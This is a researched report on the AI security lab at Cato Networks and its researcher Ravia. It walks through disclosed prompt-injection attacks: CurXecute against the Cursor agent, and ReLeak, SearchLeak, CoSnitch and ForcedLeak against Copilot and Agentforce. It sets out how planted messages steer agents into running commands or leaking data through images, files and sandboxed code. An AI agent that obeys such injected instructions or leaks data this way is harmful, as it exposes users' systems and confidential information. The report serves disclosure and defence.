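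Cato does not appear to have said who Ravia reports to, how many people work in the lab, or whether managers can delay or block a publication. The lab already had a conflict of interest before the sale, because Aim sold protection against the attacks its researchers found. But Cato has more business relationships to protect, including one with Nvidia, whose hardware it uses. ReLeak shows that the lab can still publish research on serious flaws in Microsoft's products. Critical research on a close partner, or on Cato's own products, would be better evidence of independence.

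## What has the lab found since EchoLeak, and how visible is Ravia in it?

The lab has published two major findings since EchoLeak. CurXecute (August 2025) let an outsider run commands on a programmer's computer through the code editor Cursor. ReLeak (December 2026) was a set of three new ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Both support Ravia's view that the weakness lies in how AI agents are designed. But Ravia's colleagues signed both reports, and Ravia has said very little in public since June 2025.

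### CurXecute

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Programmers can connect the agent to services such as Slack or GitHub through the Model Context Protocol. In *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, Abu (2025) described how an attacker could take control of the agent through one of these connections.

In Abu's example, the attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel. When a programmer asks Cursor to summarise recent Slack messages, the agent reads the attacker's message too. It prompts the agent to "improve" a settings file that lists the programs Cursor should start to reach outside services. The agent adds the attacker's command to the list, and Cursor runs it.

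The programmer was supposed to approve such changes, but Cursor saved the agent's suggestion before asking, so rejecting it came too late. Cursor also started anything new on the list at once, without confirmation. The command then ran with all the programmer's permissions, which an attacker could use to steal data or install ransomware.

The official record of the flaw describes a narrower gap than Abu does. According to GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), Cursor asked for approval before editing an existing settings file of this kind, but not before creating a new one. On that account, the attack would work only in a project that had no such file yet.

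Aim reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers fixed it in their main code the next day. Aim published its post on 1 August. Cato's copy is dated 8 January 2025, which must be wrong because the post describes events from June and July. Somebody probably entered the date as 1/8, and the website treated it as month first.

A more serious discrepancy concerns which version of Cursor is safe. Abu says version 1.3 fixed the flaw, but the official record lists every version before 1.3.9 as affected. A programmer who updated to 1.3 on Aim's advice may therefore have remained exposed. French reported in *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* that Cursor had not yet published its own advisory or answered questions. The official record appeared on 5 August, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency noted no exploitation that day.

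Abu and the official record both give a severity score of 8.6. This appears to be a small error, because the ratings in the record come to 8.5 under the CVSS formula, and the US National Vulnerability Database lists 8.5 for the same assessment. The database's own analysts scored the flaw 9.8, which is critical, because they judged that the attack was easier to carry out and required no account. For EchoLeak, by contrast, the analysts gave a lower score than the vendor.

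CurXecute was in one sense worse than EchoLeak, since the attacker could make the agent take actions, not just leak data. It also fits Ravia's term "LLM scope violation" poorly, because the term describes untrusted input reaching trusted data, whereas the Slack message reached the agent's ability to run programs. Abu's post does not use the term, although Ravia had introduced it less than two months earlier. The older idea of a confused deputy covers both attacks.

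French recalls that Cato had also studied these connections before it bought Aim, showing in June 2025 how instructions in a customer support ticket could make AI tools connected to Atlassian's software leak sensitive information.

### ReLeak

Simonovich published ReLeak on 3 December 2026, almost eighteen months after EchoLeak. The attacks also began with an outside email that Copilot retrieved while answering an employee's ordinary work question. According to Punto Informatico's summary of Simonovich's post, Microsoft's filter for injected instructions failed again because the attacker could make them look like legitimate requests.

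What had changed was how the data got out:

- Through an image. Copilot put the data in the web address of an image, the employee's browser loaded it, and Microsoft's search engine Bing passed the data to the attacker. This is very close to EchoLeak, with Bing in place of the Teams service.
- Through a file. Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the data hidden in a link, and saved it to the company's online storage. Microsoft's servers followed the link when they processed the file in the background.
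- Through code. Copilot can write and run small programs in a sandbox, an environment that is meant to be sealed off. Microsoft's documentation ruled out any network traffic into or out of it, but the researchers got a program to send data straight to an outside server.

Antipov (2026) reported in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that in the lab's tests of the file attack, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file. An employee watching Copilot's answers closely could not have stopped it.

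The file and code attacks also bypassed the employee's browser, so Microsoft's list of approved image sources could not have blocked them. The data left Microsoft's own servers directly, so Cato's network inspection would not have detected it either.

The lab reported the three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Faisal (2026) says in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. The code fix therefore took four to seven weeks and the other two about three months each, compared with five months for EchoLeak. As with EchoLeak, customers had nothing to install.

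Only the code flaw has a confirmed public severity score, which is 8.6, up from an initial 7.4. The public records for two of the three CVE numbers were still empty when Faisal wrote on 5 December, so outsiders cannot yet compare the lab's account with a full official one.

Cato knew of no victims or real attacks, but this is fairly weak evidence that there were none, because Cato does not have Microsoft's server records. The introduction to Faisal's article credits Microsoft with saying that no customers were affected, but the body attributes this only to Cato. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has a misleading headline and goes on to describe a "campaign" to steal data from victims. ReLeak was security research, and Microsoft had fixed all three flaws before the public heard of them.

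The lab also used AI agents to find the flaws. According to Antipov, the agents worked under the researchers' direction, writing test cases, studying why Copilot refused some of them and adjusting the next attempts. For EchoLeak, the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. It is unclear how much time the agents saved. Attackers can use the same method, and only one of their attempts has to succeed.

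### Findings by other researchers

Like Cato's lab, Varonis Threat Labs, the research team of another security company, found a hole in Copilot in 2026. In June it disclosed SearchLeak, an attack that required the victim to click a link (Taler, *SearchLeak*, 2026). The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to catch it. One click could expose emails, calendar details and company files, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

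SearchLeak combined three flaws. They included an injection through Copilot's search function and a race condition (a mistake in the timing of two steps) in how the page displayed the answer, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). Microsoft called SearchLeak critical but scored it at only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

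Varonis found another leak, CoSnitch, that summer. It used malicious links and planted false information in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft fixed this leak on its servers too.

The problem also appeared outside Microsoft's products. In 2025 Noma Security found ForcedLeak, which used indirect prompt injection to steal customer records from Salesforce's Agentforce. Gruss had named Agentforce in June as a product where he expected trouble. The flaw scored 9.4, and Salesforce's fix included securing an expired web domain that attackers could have exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

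| Finding | Published | Product | Found by | Write-up signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | Ravia |
| CurXecute | August 2025 | Cursor | Aim Labs | Abu |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Varonis | Taler |
| ReLeak | December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs | Simonovich |

### Is the weakness in the design?

Ravia wrote in 2025 that the technique behind EchoLeak might also work on other RAG chatbots and AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine said EchoLeak exploited "design flaws typical of" such systems. Abu called the pattern "intrinsic", because what the model writes determines what the agent does next.

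The later findings are good evidence that the problem is general, because they involve products from three companies, and researchers at Varonis and Noma made some of the findings without Cato's help. Willison pointed out that the pattern was older than EchoLeak.

Two of the attacks used Bing to get data out. Microsoft had dealt with the flaw in the first, SearchLeak, by the middle of June, but later that summer the lab reported ReLeak, which used a similar route and didn't require a click. Microsoft had apparently blocked one way of reaching Bing without closing the route out through it. Part of ReLeak was therefore less new than its name suggests, although removing the click made the attack considerably more dangerous.

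However, each of the lab's attacks also needed a more ordinary mistake. Cursor saved changes before the programmer had approved them, and Microsoft's sandbox was not really sealed. Engineers know how to fix such mistakes. If they closed every route by which data can leave, an attacker could still mislead the model but would have much more trouble getting data out. But vendors keep adding features that open new routes, and engineers have to secure each one. Two of the three ReLeak attacks relied on Copilot's ability to create files and run code.

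Quick repairs are weak evidence against Ravia's claim. Programmers fixed buffer overflows one at a time for decades, and many still concluded that the underlying problem was programming languages that let a program write outside its own memory. A vendor can likewise fix every reported leak while its model still cannot distinguish instructions from data. Faisal quotes Cato's conclusion in ReLeak that "too little progress has been made".

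That verdict is harder to judge because researchers publish the attacks that work, and the lab does not appear to have said how many attempts Copilot resisted. Five published flaws in a year could mean that Copilot is still easy to attack, or that more people are attacking it with better tools. The faster repairs are a modest sign of progress. There are no known victims, so nobody has yet shown how much harm the weakness does in practice.

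The findings also don't show that Ravia's preferred remedy works. ReLeak got past a guardrail after Microsoft had more than a year to improve it. Abu recommended Aim's guardrails instead, but published no test of them against CurXecute.

### Ravia's public role

EchoLeak is the only one of the lab's three main findings with Ravia's byline. Abu, who has the byline on CurXecute, had joined Aim about four months before it came out. As head of the lab, Ravia probably helped choose and review both later projects, but there appears to be no public account of what he contributed. It would be wrong to credit him personally with finding either set of flaws. Bylines are also an imperfect guide to who did the work, since such research usually involves several people.

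Ravia's statements to the press are just as scarce. He commented publicly on ForcedLeak, but another company discovered it. Executives have made most of the public comments about Cato's AI security. Getz presented the product launch in March 2026, and Kramer spoke for the company in the Globes report on the November hacking challenge.

No dated talk by Ravia since June 2025 seems to be on record. The talk on AI agents that Cato Networks mentions may well be recent, though, because few people were lecturing on that subject before 2023. Ravia may prefer to avoid publicity, as many people from secret military units do, or Cato may prefer to have its executives represent it publicly.

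The lab has not published much either. ReLeak appears to be the only research it released under its own name in 2026, sixteen months after CurXecute. Its researchers may have spent much of that time on Cato's products, since building guardrails and helping customers were always part of their job. Little of that work would be public.
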